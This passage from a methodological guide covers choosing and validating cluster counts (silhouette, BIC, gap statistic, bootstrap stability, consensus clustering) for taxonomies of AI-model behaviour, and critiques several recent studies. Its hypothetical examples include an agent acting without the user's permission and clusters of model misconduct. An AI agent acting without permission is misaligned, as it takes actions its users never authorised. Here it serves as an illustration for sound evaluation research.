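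Two taxonomies can also have similar numbers of clusters but many different categories. In one run with the target range, Löwe and Silcock compared their 20 clusters of voice requests with the 18 human domains. Their method split the domain "play" into music, spoken audio and games, and separated reminders from other calendar requests. It also merged requests for takeaway food with searches for nearby places. Most of these changes are defensible, and someone designing an assistant might prefer either version.

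Some labels depend on information that isn't in the text. In MASSIVE, the request "i need a cup of coffee" belongs to the domain of connected devices, on the assumption that a smart coffee machine will handle it. MASSIVE defines 60 intents, but one of them, a type of cooking query, has no examples among the 2,974 requests, so a perfect sorting by intent would have 59 clusters.

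## Choosing a number of clusters with fit scores and reference data

In the scribe study, the same 618 findings gave from 17 to 54 clusters depending on the settings, so an analyst needs a way to choose among them. A common method is to cluster the items at several resolutions, score how well each result fits the embeddings, and keep the best. But different scores measure different things, and they give different answers even for the eight items from the previous section. Those items, at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14, form two groups of four, each made up of two pairs.

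### The elbow

K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between items and their centroids, also called the sum of squared errors (SSE). For the eight items, the SSE is 220 with one cluster, 20 with two, 11 with three, 2 with four and 0 with eight. We can't choose k by finding the lowest SSE, because it keeps falling until every item has its own cluster. The elbow method is to plot the SSE against k and pick the point where the curve bends and flattens out. Here, going from one cluster to two removes 200 of the 220, and the curve looks flat after that, so the elbow is at two.

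The bend depends on how the analyst draws the plot. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the second drop now looks almost as large as the first, because going from one cluster to two cuts the error by a factor of 11 and going from two to four cuts it by a factor of 10. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the belief that an elbow marks the right number as "statistical folklore".

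*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) tested the elbow method on five artificial data sets. Two contained three clusters, one contained 25, one was an even scatter and one was a single bell-shaped cloud. The elbow plots looked much the same for all five. On the data with 25 clusters, eight automatic elbow finders gave estimates from 3 to 38. Some estimates also changed with the range of k plotted. For example, the elbow finder Kneedle found 8 clusters when the largest k was 50 and 10 when it was 100.

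### The silhouette and the pull towards coarse groups

Analysts also choose the k with the highest average silhouette score, which measures how much closer each item lies to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. As a rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is considered strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak, although high values are harder to reach in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

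The variance ratio criterion, which Caliński and Harabasz proposed in the 1970s, starts from the squared error instead. With n items, it is

((SSE for one cluster − SSE for k clusters) / (k − 1)) ÷ (SSE for k clusters / (n − k)).

One of the two scores is higher when the clusters' centroids are far apart compared with the spread inside the clusters, and it includes a penalty for each extra cluster. The two scores give different numbers of clusters for the eight items.

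| k | Squared error | Mean silhouette | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.76 | 60 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.69 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.66 | 145 |

The item at 0 shows why the silhouette score is higher with two clusters than with four. With two clusters, the item's average distance is 2.67 to the rest of its own cluster and 12 to the other cluster, which gives a score of 0.78. With four, the distance within its own cluster falls to 1, but the nearest other cluster is now the pair at 3 and 4, only 3.5 away on average, so the score falls to 0.71. Splitting a group always creates a close neighbour, which counts against the split even when there is a clear gap between the parts.

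The number of clusters with the highest mean silhouette can also change when the finer groups do not. If the right-hand half moves closer, so that the gap in the middle is 3 instead of 6, the mean silhouette is 0.65 for two clusters and still 0.66 for four. Four clusters now score highest, although each pair is as tight as before and as far from the other pair in its half.

This matters for taxonomies of behaviour because embeddings tend to separate texts by subject. Suppose the texts about an agent's database work are far from those about its web work, and each subject contains two tight groups close together, one where the agent asks the user and one where it acts without permission. Splitting the texts into two clusters by subject will probably give the highest silhouette. An analyst who keeps only that clustering loses the distinction between asking and acting without permission, which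 a safety reviewer wanted, even though it was present in the data.

In Schubert's tests, the silhouette gave 21 clusters where there were 25, because it merged those that touched. It gave four for the even scatter and three for the single cloud. The silhouette is calculated by comparing clusters, so it has no value at k = 1 and can't show that the data contain no clusters.

### The Bayesian information criterion

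A mixture model treats the items as random draws from k clumps, usually bell-shaped, and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores such a model as

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the fitted model makes the data, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of items. In this form, lower is better. An extra clump always helps the fit, so the first term sets a price on it.

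BIC's fit term grows in proportion to the number of items, while its penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. If we assume bell-shaped clusters of equal width, the eight items give a BIC of 49.4 for two clusters and 50.4 for four, so two is slightly better. If every item occurs twice, the values are 93.3 and 89.8, and four is better. The positions are the same in both cases, so the result changes only because there are more data. With a large enough collection, BIC can detect groups that the silhouette misses.

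The same property causes trouble when real groups aren't bell-shaped, which is likely for text. A mixture model may need several clumps to cover one irregular group, as it probably did with the time metaphors, and a larger sample justifies even more clumps.

The number of clusters chosen by BIC also depends on the shape clumps are allowed to take. In 128 dimensions, each extra round clump adds 130 quantities to estimate, while a clump that can stretch in any direction adds 8,385. For 2,150 items, the BIC penalty for one more clump is about 1,000 if it is round and 64,000 if it can stretch. The same embeddings will usually support far fewer stretched clumps than round ones, so a count chosen by BIC is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the shape.

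Unlike the silhouette, BIC can return one cluster. In Schubert's tests, it did so for the single bell-shaped cloud, but the result for the even scatter depended on the formula. The version in X-means, an algorithm that adds clusters as long as BIC improves, gave 25 clusters, the maximum allowed. Schubert thinks that formula contains an error, and a corrected version gave one cluster.

### Comparing with data that have no clusters

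In any data set, some value of k will have the best silhouette score, even if the data has no clusters. Before treating that score as evidence of clusters, an analyst has to know how high the best score would be in similar data without clusters.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built this comparison into the gap statistic. The analyst generates many reference data sets with no clusters, runs the same algorithm on them, and calculates

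Gap(k) = average of ln SSE in the reference data − ln SSE in the real data.

A large gap means that k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit structureless data. The rule selects the smallest k (possibly 1) for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random variation between reference sets.

The rule can still stop too early. Suppose a thousand items sit at each of the eight positions, which makes random variation negligible, and the reference items are spread evenly between 0 and 14. The gap is −0.52 for one cluster, 0.49 for two, 0.28 for three and 1.41 for four. The rule stops at two because the gap is smaller at three, so it misses the much larger gap at four. An analyst who plots the whole gap curve will see both levels.

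Schubert suggests a simpler baseline, in which the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k when the data has no clusters. In the data with 25 clusters, the largest improvement over this baseline came at k = 8 and the last at k = 25. Schubert treats both as potentially useful, since 8 clusters capture the broad layout and 25 capture the finest division. For the eight items, the same calculation gives a large improvement at k = 2, almost none at k = 3, another large one at k = 4, and none after that.

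The gap statistic depends on the reference data. Tibshirani and colleagues describe spreading the reference items evenly, either over the range of each coordinate or in a box aligned with the directions in which the real data vary most. Both methods imitate text embeddings poorly, because real texts occupy a small, oddly shaped part of a space with 768 coordinates. Almost any collection of texts will therefore look clustered next to an evenly filled box. In Schubert's tests, the gap statistic correctly gave one cluster for the bell-shaped cloud but not for the even scatter, and its results on the harder data sets changed with the random seed.

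A stricter reference for embeddings is a single bell-shaped cloud of points with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the real vectors. The analyst should run reference sets drawn from this cloud through every step of the pipeline, including UMAP if used. If the real data reach a silhouette of 0.30 and 99 of 100 reference sets stay below 0.15, the embeddings have structure that the cloud lacks. If the reference sets often reach 0.28, the real data's peak of 0.30 is weak evidence of such structure.

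As with the permutation test in *FailureScope*, even a clearly better score than on the reference data doesn't confirm the value of k. Texts that form one long curved band with no gaps also differ from a bell-shaped reference cloud. K-means will cut the band into pieces and score better than it does on the reference, but the analyst still chooses the number of pieces.

### Why testing the clusters on their own data gives false positives

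Many analysts cluster the outputs, run a standard statistical test for a difference between two of the clusters, and report a tiny p-value as proof that the groups are distinct. The test nearly always finds a significant difference because the clustering algorithm formed the groups by separating outputs that differ.

K-means can split a single group into two clusters whose averages differ significantly. For example, if 100 numbers are drawn from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, k-means with k = 2 will cut them near the middle. The numbers on the right will average about 0.8 and those on the left about −0.8, with little spread inside each half. A t-test, which compares the difference in averages with the variation expected by chance, gives a t of about 13, where a value of 2 is already enough for significance at the usual 5% level.

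Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 items with two features each from one bell-shaped distribution, used agglomerative clustering to split them into three clusters, and tested a randomly chosen pair of clusters for a difference in averages. Across 2,000 such data sets, the standard test gave false positives far more often than its stated error rate allows.

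Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the data, assigned each item in the other part to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the second part. The false positives remained because the values in the second part still decided which cluster each item joined, even though they played no role in choosing the cut. In the bell curve example, a new number goes into the right-hand cluster because it is large, so the new right-hand cluster again has the higher average.

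Their own test accounts for how the clusters arose. It calculates how often the centroids (the cluster averages) would be at least this far apart if there were no true difference, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. To find those data sets, it moves the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centroids and checks whether the algorithm still returns them. In one example, the centroids are 4 apart and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances in that range, which makes it much less surprising than it would be among all possible distances.

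*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) develops a version for k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) develops one that tests a single feature, such as the length of a reply. Both papers address the same inflated error rate in the standard tests.

The assumptions of the 2020 test fit text embeddings badly. Its basic form requires that items be independent and that random variation be uncorrelated between coordinates and the same size in each. But embedding coordinates are correlated, and forty steps from one agent run are not independent.

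Another limit would remain even with better statistics. In Gao and colleagues' model, every item can have its own true position, and the test checks whether the average true position differs between two clusters. If the true positions form an unbroken line from formal to casual replies, the two ends do differ, and the test should detect this. A significant result therefore rules out one kind of illusion but doesn't show that there is a gap between the clusters. Other tests check whether the data need more clusters than a simpler model allows, or whether a particular split in a tree is justified.

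### How recent studies have used the scores

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues make the strongest claim for a fit score in *NaiAD* (2026). To study how language models work advertisements into answers, they paired 1,986 user queries with advertisements and had Claude 4.5 Opus write out a "Logical Bridge", the reasoning that leads from the query to the product. They embedded the bridges, reduced the embeddings to 30 dimensions with PCA, and ran k-means. The average silhouette peaked at k = 4, which they say validates that models' behaviour converges on four cognitive strategies: appeals to shared values, to lifestyle, to emotion and to craftsmanship.

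A peak at four can't support that claim, since Schubert also got one from evenly scattered points. The appendix on clustering describes no comparison with structureless data. It cites an elbow in the squared error as supporting evidence but calls it "subtle", while the main text calls it "clear". Reducing the data to 30 coordinates also removed a good deal of the variation, since keeping 85% of it would have taken 96 coordinates. One model, Claude, wrote all the bridges on request, so the clusters describe how Claude explains an advertisement when told to plan one, which may differ from how models in general place advertisements.

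Later data from the project can't settle the question either, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the four strategies into the prompts that generated the rest of the data set and assigned one at random to each response. If most of these responses fit one of the four strategies, that shows the model followed instructions. The strategies may be good instructions even if the model didn't have exactly four to begin with.

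Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, also chose k by silhouette but claimed much less for the result. They let three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and embedded each stretch of ten rounds, so three conversations gave 300 embeddings per model. For each model they tried k from 2 to 10, with 30 random starts each. They treated silhouettes within 0.005 of the best as ties, excluded results with very small clusters, checked agreement between starts, and took the smallest remaining k. The tie rule sensibly avoids reading meaning into a difference in the third decimal place, but it favours coarse answers. Because the search starts at k = 2, it also cannot find that the data form a single cluster.

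Kong and colleagues then found that cluster membership was associated far more strongly with which conversation a stretch came from than with whether it came early or late. For at least one model, the clusters matched the three conversations exactly, so a fourth conversation might well have added a fourth cluster. The centroids were also close together, with an average cosine distance of 0.162. Kong and colleagues call the clusters "a discrete description of the same continuous embedding space" and do not present the number of clusters as a discovery.

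The forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* relies on agreement between four methods. Its author fed the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection to the model DeepSeek-V3, and after each one told the model to "deeply feel into" whichever part of itself was most alive. The author embedded the replies, reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, and estimated the best number of clusters using DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN; the silhouette; BIC for a mixture model; and the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the spread of neighbouring clusters by the distance between their centroids. All four gave five clusters. The author takes this agreement as a sign that the clusters are real and, tentatively, that they are states the model tends to settle into.

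Agreement among four methods is better evidence than a result from one, especially since the silhouette and the variance ratio give different cluster counts even for a set of eight numbers. But all four methods used the same UMAP output. If UMAP had split one continuous spread of replies into five separate groups, each method would have found five clusters. The silhouette and Davies–Bouldin also measure nearly the same thing. A stronger check would repeat the analysis without UMAP, or run structureless vectors through UMAP and count how often the four methods still agree on a number of clusters.

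The five clusters may also reflect the conversations more than the model. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and the author traces a "sensual / embodied" cluster to them. Another cluster seems to be replies in languages other than English. A commenter suggested repeating the study with a very different question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the five clusters then disappeared, they would be specific to the original combination of conversations and question. No fit score can detect this problem, because the clusters could be perfectly separated and still come from the prompt.

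### Whether there is a true number to find

Scores that disagree might just mean that nobody has found the right one yet. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gives a reason to doubt this. The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes the distances between items and returns a grouping, and it sets out three conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

(a) scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the grouping unchanged;

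(b) richness: for every possible grouping, there are some distances that would make the rule return it;

(c) consistency: if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

Kleinberg proved that no rule meets all three. The eight items illustrate the proof. Suppose a rule meets (a) and (c), and returns the two halves for some distances and the four pairs for others. If we start from the distances that give the halves and shrink those inside each half, especially those within pairs, the rule must still return the halves, by consistency. If we start from the distances that give the pairs and stretch those between pairs, especially those between the halves, the rule must still return the pairs, also by consistency. With the right amounts of shrinking, stretching and rescaling, both routes end at the same distances,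 so the rule would have to return two different groupings for the same data. A rule that meets (a) and (c) can therefore never return both a grouping and a finer version of it, which violates richness.

Familiar methods each violate at least one of the three conditions. Fixing k violates richness. Joining items below a fixed distance violates scale invariance, which is why doubling every distance changed the count in the previous section. Choosing k by the best silhouette violates consistency. If the members of each pair among the eight items move to within 0.01 of each other, and the two halves move far enough apart that no distance between them shrinks, the k with the best silhouette changes from two to four. Most people would also choose four clusters here, because the four tight pairs stand out. That makes consistency the easiest of the three conditions to reject, and later theorists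 have modified the conditions so that some standard methods satisfy them.

The theorem concerns rules that use only the distances between items, whereas someone building a taxonomy also knows what the items are and what the categories are for. A particular data set may still contain separate groups, and some groupings may still be better than others.

The statistician Christian Hennig makes that extra knowledge central in *What are the true clusters?* (2015). He argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim, since some uses call for small differences inside each cluster and others for wide gaps between them. Researchers should therefore state which qualities they want and why. Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon had similarly argued in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what its user will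 do with it. On this view, the four advertising strategies in *NaiAD* should be judged by whether they help people write or detect advertisements, not by a silhouette peak.

Analysts still have good reason to look for real separation between clusters. They can find a purpose to suit almost any number of clusters, particularly after seeing them, but another researcher can look for a reported gap in the data and fail to find it. A clear gap also makes sorting more reliable. If very few outputs fall between asking the user and acting without permission, reviewers will rarely disagree about where an output belongs, and small changes in the threshold won't affect the number of clusters. A gap can also point to a cause, such as a stock refusal or a tool that always fails in the same way. Someone who assumed from the start that behaviour is continuous would have no reason to look for such a cause.

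Hennig doesn't deny that reality makes some distinctions hard to avoid, so the two positions are closer than they may seem. The purpose determines in what respect items should be alike and how much detail is useful. Whether the items fall into separate groups at that level depends on the data, and a comparison with structureless data can help to show whether they do. For the eight items, the purpose can determine whether to use two clusters or four, but nothing in the distances supports three, even though the mean silhouette is higher for three than for four.

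## Checking whether the same clusters come back

K-means has two equally good ways to divide the eight items at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 11, 13 and 14 into three clusters, since it can split either half into pairs. Both results have the same mean silhouette, so the score does not show that the choice between them is arbitrary. An analyst who runs the algorithm ten times will probably notice, because some runs return one result and some the other. With two or four clusters, there is only one best result.

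Stability is the extent to which the same clusters reappear when the seed, the sample or the settings change. An unstable cluster is a poor candidate for a named behaviour because the next person to run the pipeline may not find it. But a cluster can be stable and still be an arbitrary slice of the data, for reasons that depend on how the analyst measures stability.

### Repeating the clustering

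The procedure has five steps:

1. Cluster the items and record every setting.
2. Change the random seed or draw a new sample of items, and leave the settings alone.
3. Rerun every stage of the pipeline that the change could affect, including UMAP.
4. Match the new clusters to the original ones.
5. Measure the agreement, then repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

Rerunning the pipeline with a new seed tests only the effect of its random choices, as with the three UMAP seeds in the scribe study. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN returns identical clusters for every seed, even on data with no groups. Rerunning the pipeline on a new sample tests whether another batch of outputs would give the same clusters, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

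*Clustering stability*, von Luxburg's (2010) overview of the theory, lists several ways to vary the data. Analysts can leave out a random share of the items, add noise to the vectors, or draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many items as the original but can repeat some and omit others. Too large a change destroys the structure that the analyst is looking for, while too small a change makes any clustering look stable. Von Luxburg adds that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

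The result also depends on what the analyst resamples. All 11 findings in the scribe study's thumb-splint cluster came from a single consultation. A bootstrap of the 618 findings would nearly always include several of them, so the cluster would appear stable. A bootstrap of the 142 consultations would miss that consultation about 37% of the time, and the cluster would then disappear. When the items being clustered are an agent's steps, the equivalent is to resample whole runs.

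The analyst has to match clusters between runs because cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next. If the two runs used different samples, the analyst can either compare only the items in both or assign each missing item to the nearest centroid. One simple way to measure the distance between two runs is to pair their clusters so that as few items as possible are in mismatched clusters, then take the share of items that still are. For the two ways of dividing the eight items into three clusters, the best pairing leaves four items in mismatched clusters, a distance of 0.5.

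### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids matching by looking at pairs of items. Let *A* be the number of pairs that share a cluster in one grouping, *B* the number that share a cluster in the other, *S* the number that share a cluster in both, and *N* the number of all pairs. If the clusters kept their sizes but the items were shuffled at random, we would expect *S* to be *AB/N*. The index is

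ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

The eight items form 28 pairs. Both three-cluster groupings have one cluster of four items, which contains six pairs, and two clusters of two, which contain one pair each, so *A* and *B* are both 8. Four pairs are together in both groupings: 0 with 1, 3 with 4, 10 with 11, and 13 with 14. The number expected by chance is 8 × 8 / 28, or about 2.29. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.29) / (8 − 2.29) = 0.30. Without the correction for chance, the groupings would look much more alike, because they agree on 20 of the 28 pairs, 16 of which are separated in both.

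Large clusters dominate the ARI, because the number of pairs in a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size. The scribe study's cluster of 111 findings contains 6,105 pairs and a cluster of ten contains 45, so a small cluster can disappear with almost no effect on the ARI. The ARI also gives low scores to groupings that differ only in how finely they divide the items. The two halves and the four pairs of the eight items have an ARI of 0.36, although the pairs only subdivide the halves. A low ARI can therefore mean that runs group the items in conflicting ways, or that they find the same structure at different levels of detail. Comparing the number of clusters in each run helps to distinguish the two cases.

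With HDBSCAN, the analyst must also decide whether to include unassigned items in the comparison. Excluding them usually raises the ARI, since their assignments tend to be the ones that change, so the analyst should report the choice.

### When a language model does the grouping

Some systems have a language model sort the items directly. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that improves the prompts of several agents working together. When the agents fail a task, the system gives hints to one agent at a time until the task succeeds. A language model then writes a note on how that agent's prompt should change. In a separate call, the model groups the notes by the failure they address and sets the number of groups.

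Chu and colleagues grouped the same notes five times. The ARI was 0.515 for notes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and 0.412 for notes from PUPA, a test of delegating tasks without exposing private details. They think this above-chance agreement suggests that the method captures recurring structure. That is reasonable, but beating chance is a weak test for groupings of the same notes under the same instructions. Agreement was higher across the three seeds in the scribe study, at 0.667 to 0.808, though on different material. Chu and colleagues don't report how many groups each run produced alongside these scores, so the runs may have disagreed about how to sort the notes or only about how finely to divide them.

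Getting the same groups each time may not matter much for Chu and colleagues' purpose. When they grouped the notes by embeddings instead, the final task scores changed by less than 0.6 points on four of five benchmarks. On PUPA, even random groups scored 94.8, against 95.2 for the language model's groups. The system tests each revised prompt before adopting it, so a badly formed group does little harm. There would be no such test if someone published the groups from one run as a list of the agents' failure modes.

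A language model's groups can also depend on the order in which it reads the items. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, took 250 samples from each of several collections of conversations and had GPT-4.1 give each sample either an existing label or a new one. The clusters changed with the order of the data, because labels created for early conversations are reused for later ones. TopicGPT also reads texts one at a time, so it could have the same problem. Soroka and colleagues cross-tabulate pairs of runs but give no agreement score, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the results for *AgentGrad*. Stability tests of this kind of method should still include shuffling the items.

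On a set of online shopping tasks, GPT-4.1 put everything under a single label, "Online Shopping and Purchase". A method that did this every time would be perfectly stable, but the analyst would learn nothing from it.

In their own method, Soroka and colleagues run k-means with too many clusters on purpose, then use a language model to decide which similar clusters to merge. They report highly stable clusters for all their collections except two, on programming help and insurance underwriting. They suggest that these two are hard to label because each allows more than one sensible scheme. The insurance conversations, for example, could be grouped by underwriting task or by the type of business seeking cover. Finding this kind of instability is useful because it shows that the analyst hasn't settled on a grouping criterion.

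### Which clusters come back

An ARI describes the whole grouping, but someone using a taxonomy often needs to know about a single cluster. The Jaccard overlap between two clusters is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The clusters {0, 1, 3, 4} and {0, 1} share two items out of four, so their overlap is 0.5.

Christian Hennig's bootstrap uses Jaccard similarity to test each cluster separately. The analyst clusters the original items, then draws a bootstrap sample and clusters that too. For each original cluster, the analyst keeps only the members that appear in the sample, finds the new cluster that overlaps with them most, and records the Jaccard value. The analyst repeats this for a hundred or more samples and averages the values for each original cluster. As a rule of thumb, Hennig treats a cluster as stable if its average is 0.75 or more and advises against trusting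 one with an average below 0.6.

The method can identify dependable clusters even when the number of clusters is in doubt. Suppose we add two items, at 30 and 31, to the original eight and run k-means with k = 4. The new pair forms its own cluster every time. The other three clusters cover the original eight items and vary with which half the algorithm splits. If it splits each half equally often, {30, 31} has an average overlap of 1, while the other three clusters average 0.75, because each returns unchanged in half the runs and overlaps by 0.5 in the rest. We can report {30, 31} as a cluster with confidence without knowing whether the other items form two, three or four groups.

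The example also shows that 0.75 is a lenient standard, because the three unstable clusters just reach it even though each returns whole only half the time. A cluster that always returns with a few changes can have the same average, so the analyst should also look at the spread of values.

In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a version of this bootstrap to group language models. They wanted a small panel of models whose combined vote would predict future events well. They gave 350 questions to 25 models, embedded the written reasoning, averaged the embeddings for each model, and clustered the 25 averages with k-means. The silhouette was highest for two clusters, at 0.334, and fell to 0.237 for three, but they chose three because a panel with one model from each of two clusters often ties. On one test set, a tie-break decided 72 of 100 questions with two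 clusters and 32 with three.

They then drew 500 bootstrap samples of the questions and repeated the clustering on each. The average Jaccard overlap for three clusters was 0.767. They describe this as reasonably stable and cite it, along with the silhouette, as evidence that the structure is reproducible. Because they resampled questions and not models, the result supports only the claim that these 25 models would fall into similar groups if they answered other questions of the same kinds. A different set of 25 models might form more or fewer groups.

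The 0.767 is also an average over all three clusters. It could come from one cluster at 0.95 and two at about 0.675, and the lower two would miss Hennig's standard. The bootstrap also doesn't test the choice of algorithm. K-means produced groups of 12, 8 and 5 models, whereas agglomerative clustering with the same k put Grok 4.3 in a cluster by itself. A silhouette of 0.237 means the groups are barely separate. Chetlapalli and colleagues say they don't regard the clusters as intrinsic types of model, and the evidence supports that caution more than it supports their description of a reproducible structure.

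### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther's prediction strength, from 2005, tests whether clusters found in one half of the data can predict those in the other:

1. Split the items at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into k clusters.
3. Assign every test item to the nearest centroid from the training half.
4. For each test cluster, calculate the share of its pairs that this assignment keeps together.
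5. Take the lowest share among the k test clusters, and average that figure over many random splits.

Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest k whose prediction strength is at least about 0.8. A single cluster always scores 1, so this rule, unlike the silhouette, can select k = 1, indicating that the data don't divide at all.

Suppose that each half of the data has one item at each of our eight positions. With two or four clusters, the halves agree and the prediction strength is 1. With three, {0, 1, 3, 4} might be one cluster in the test half but two in the training half. Only two of its six pairs then stay together, so the lowest share is 0.33. If the halves agree half the time, the average is 0.67, which is too low to pass. With five clusters, k-means has to split one of four equally tight pairs, usually a different one in each half. The rule selects the largest number of clusters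 that still predicts new data, so it selects four here, whereas the silhouette selected two.

Taking the lowest share lets one unreliable cluster rule out a value of k. It also makes the score reflect small clusters, which usually have little effect on the ARI. However, a taxonomy with 50 entries will almost certainly contain a weak cluster, and it makes little sense to reject the other 49 because of it. For a taxonomy that large, the separate shares from step 4 are more useful than the final score.

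### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering, which Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003 for gene data, records how often each pair of items ends up together:

1. Choose k and draw many random subsamples, often 80% of the items each time.
2. Cluster each subsample into k clusters.
3. For every pair, divide the number of runs that put the two items together by the number of runs that included both. This is the pair's consensus value.
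4. Arrange the values in a matrix, with similar items side by side, and repeat for other values of k.

If the clusters are perfectly stable, every value in the consensus matrix is 0 or 1 and the matrix shows clean blocks. Values in between mark pairs that the algorithm only sometimes puts in the same cluster. The proportion of ambiguously clustered pairs (PAC) is the share of pairs with a value between, for example, 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst picks the k with the lowest PAC, and can get final clusters by running agglomerative clustering on the consensus values.

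For the eight items, we can compare this with the other measures. The table assumes that equally good k-means results are equally common.

| k | Average ARI between two runs | Prediction strength | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

All three measures rule out three and five clusters, but they differ on which is worse. ARI and PAC rate five as more stable than three. PAC favours five partly because finer clusters keep more pairs apart in every run, and it counts those pairs as settled. The guide to the software package *M3C* warns that PAC is biased towards larger k, although PAC found the right number more reliably than six alternatives in one set of simulations.

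The matrix takes a lot of computing resources for large collections, since 100,000 conversations form about five billion pairs. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* proposes using tiny subsamples to reduce the computation needed for the repeated clustering.

A more serious problem is that consensus clustering can show clean blocks for data that have no clusters. When researchers simulated about 300 items spread evenly over a disc and ran k-means on 250 subsamples, the matrix looked convincingly stable for two, three and four clusters, and even more stable for seven or eight. Points spread evenly over a square gave the cleanest blocks at four clusters, probably because one formed at each corner. The overall shape of the data made the algorithm divide them in the same places each time, even though there were no gaps between groups.

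The same problem affects real data. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research programme, used consensus clustering to report four subtypes of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Simulated data with the same correlations between genes, but no clusters, produced blocks just as crisp at k = 4. The crisp blocks were therefore not evidence for the subtypes. This doesn't disprove the subtypes, and the silhouette did show more structure in the tumour data than in the simulations. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) likewise finds that Monti's method favours high values of k and gives many false positives. To correct for this, it compares the stability of the real data with that of structureless reference data, as with the fit scores in the previous section.

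### Why a wrong number can be stable

The problem extends beyond consensus clustering. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in 2006 that stability need not depend on whether k is right. Their result concerns an idealised k-means that always finds the clustering with the lowest squared error. As the sample grows, this algorithm becomes perfectly stable if a single clustering is best for the given k, but some instability remains if several tie for best.

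Ties usually come from symmetry, which has little to do with the number of groups. The eight items are unstable at three clusters only because the two halves are mirror images. Suppose thousands of items sit at each position and we move those at 13 and 14 to 13.1 and 14.1. Splitting the right half now gives a slightly lower squared error than splitting the left, so the ideal algorithm will split the right half in almost every sample. Three clusters are now stable, although the case for them has hardly improved. Real data are rarely symmetrical, so with enough data the ideal algorithm would be stable for any k, an implication von Luxburg calls "distressing".

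A sensible k can also be unstable. Suppose a model's outputs form one large, round cloud of ordinary replies and two small, tight groups of different kinds of misconduct, which lie near each other and far from the cloud. Three clusters would be a sensible answer. But if the two groups contain few enough outputs, k-means lowers the squared error more by splitting the cloud in two and putting both kinds of misconduct in one cluster. It can split a round cloud equally well in any direction, so the split changes from sample to sample. An analyst who saw this instability might abandon k = 3 and conclude that the data have less structure than they do.

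In her overview, von Luxburg argues that stability still has some use because, even when every k eventually becomes stable, some do so faster than others. The speed depends on how many items lie near the boundaries between clusters, since a small shift in a boundary reassigns only those items. If k is too large, the algorithm has to split a real group, so a boundary runs through a crowded area and many items change clusters. If k is right or too small, the boundaries can run through the empty space between groups. Instability is therefore evidence that k is too large, but a k that is too small can also be stable.

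The ordinary k-means algorithm often stops at a result that is not the best, which can make this warning clearer. When the data consist of two well-separated bell-shaped groups and each group receives at least one starting centre, k = 2 gives the same result in nearly every run. With k = 3, about half the runs split one group and half split the other, depending on where the extra centre starts. Analysts who keep only the best of many starts lose some of this information. Chetlapalli and colleagues used 50 starts for each clustering, which makes their results more repeatable but brings the algorithm closer to the ideal algorithm, which can be stable at the wrong k.

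This defence depends on the data containing well-separated groups that k-means can describe by their centres. An analyst who has other evidence of such groups can use stability to help count them. Tamkin and colleagues, however, describe conversations with Claude as a continuous spread. Data like that have no well-separated groups, so a stable k may reflect only the overall shape of the data. Von Luxburg also noted in 2010 that nobody had convincingly compared the many versions of the stability method on a wide range of data.

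Two clusters may hold the same behaviour even where the groups are separate and every cluster returns. The coding agent's two clusters of blind retrying, one for Python and one for JavaScript, could both return in every one of 500 bootstrap samples, each with a Jaccard overlap near 1 with its original cluster. The cluster count would be stable but would include one behaviour twice. The agent's mixed cluster of permission errors could return just as reliably.

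## Finding near-duplicate clusters and deciding whether to merge them

A stability test never compares the clusters in one run with each other, so it can't reveal duplicates such as the coding agent's two clusters of blind retrying, one for Python and one for JavaScript. Fifty clusters form 1,225 pairs, so analysts usually shortlist the likely duplicates before reading them. A careful version of the procedure has seven steps:

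1. List candidate pairs, starting with those whose centroids have a high cosine similarity.
2. Compare the clusters' distinctive terms, which are words much more common in one cluster than in the whole collection.
3. Read members of both clusters, including some near the centroid, some at the edge and some drawn at random.
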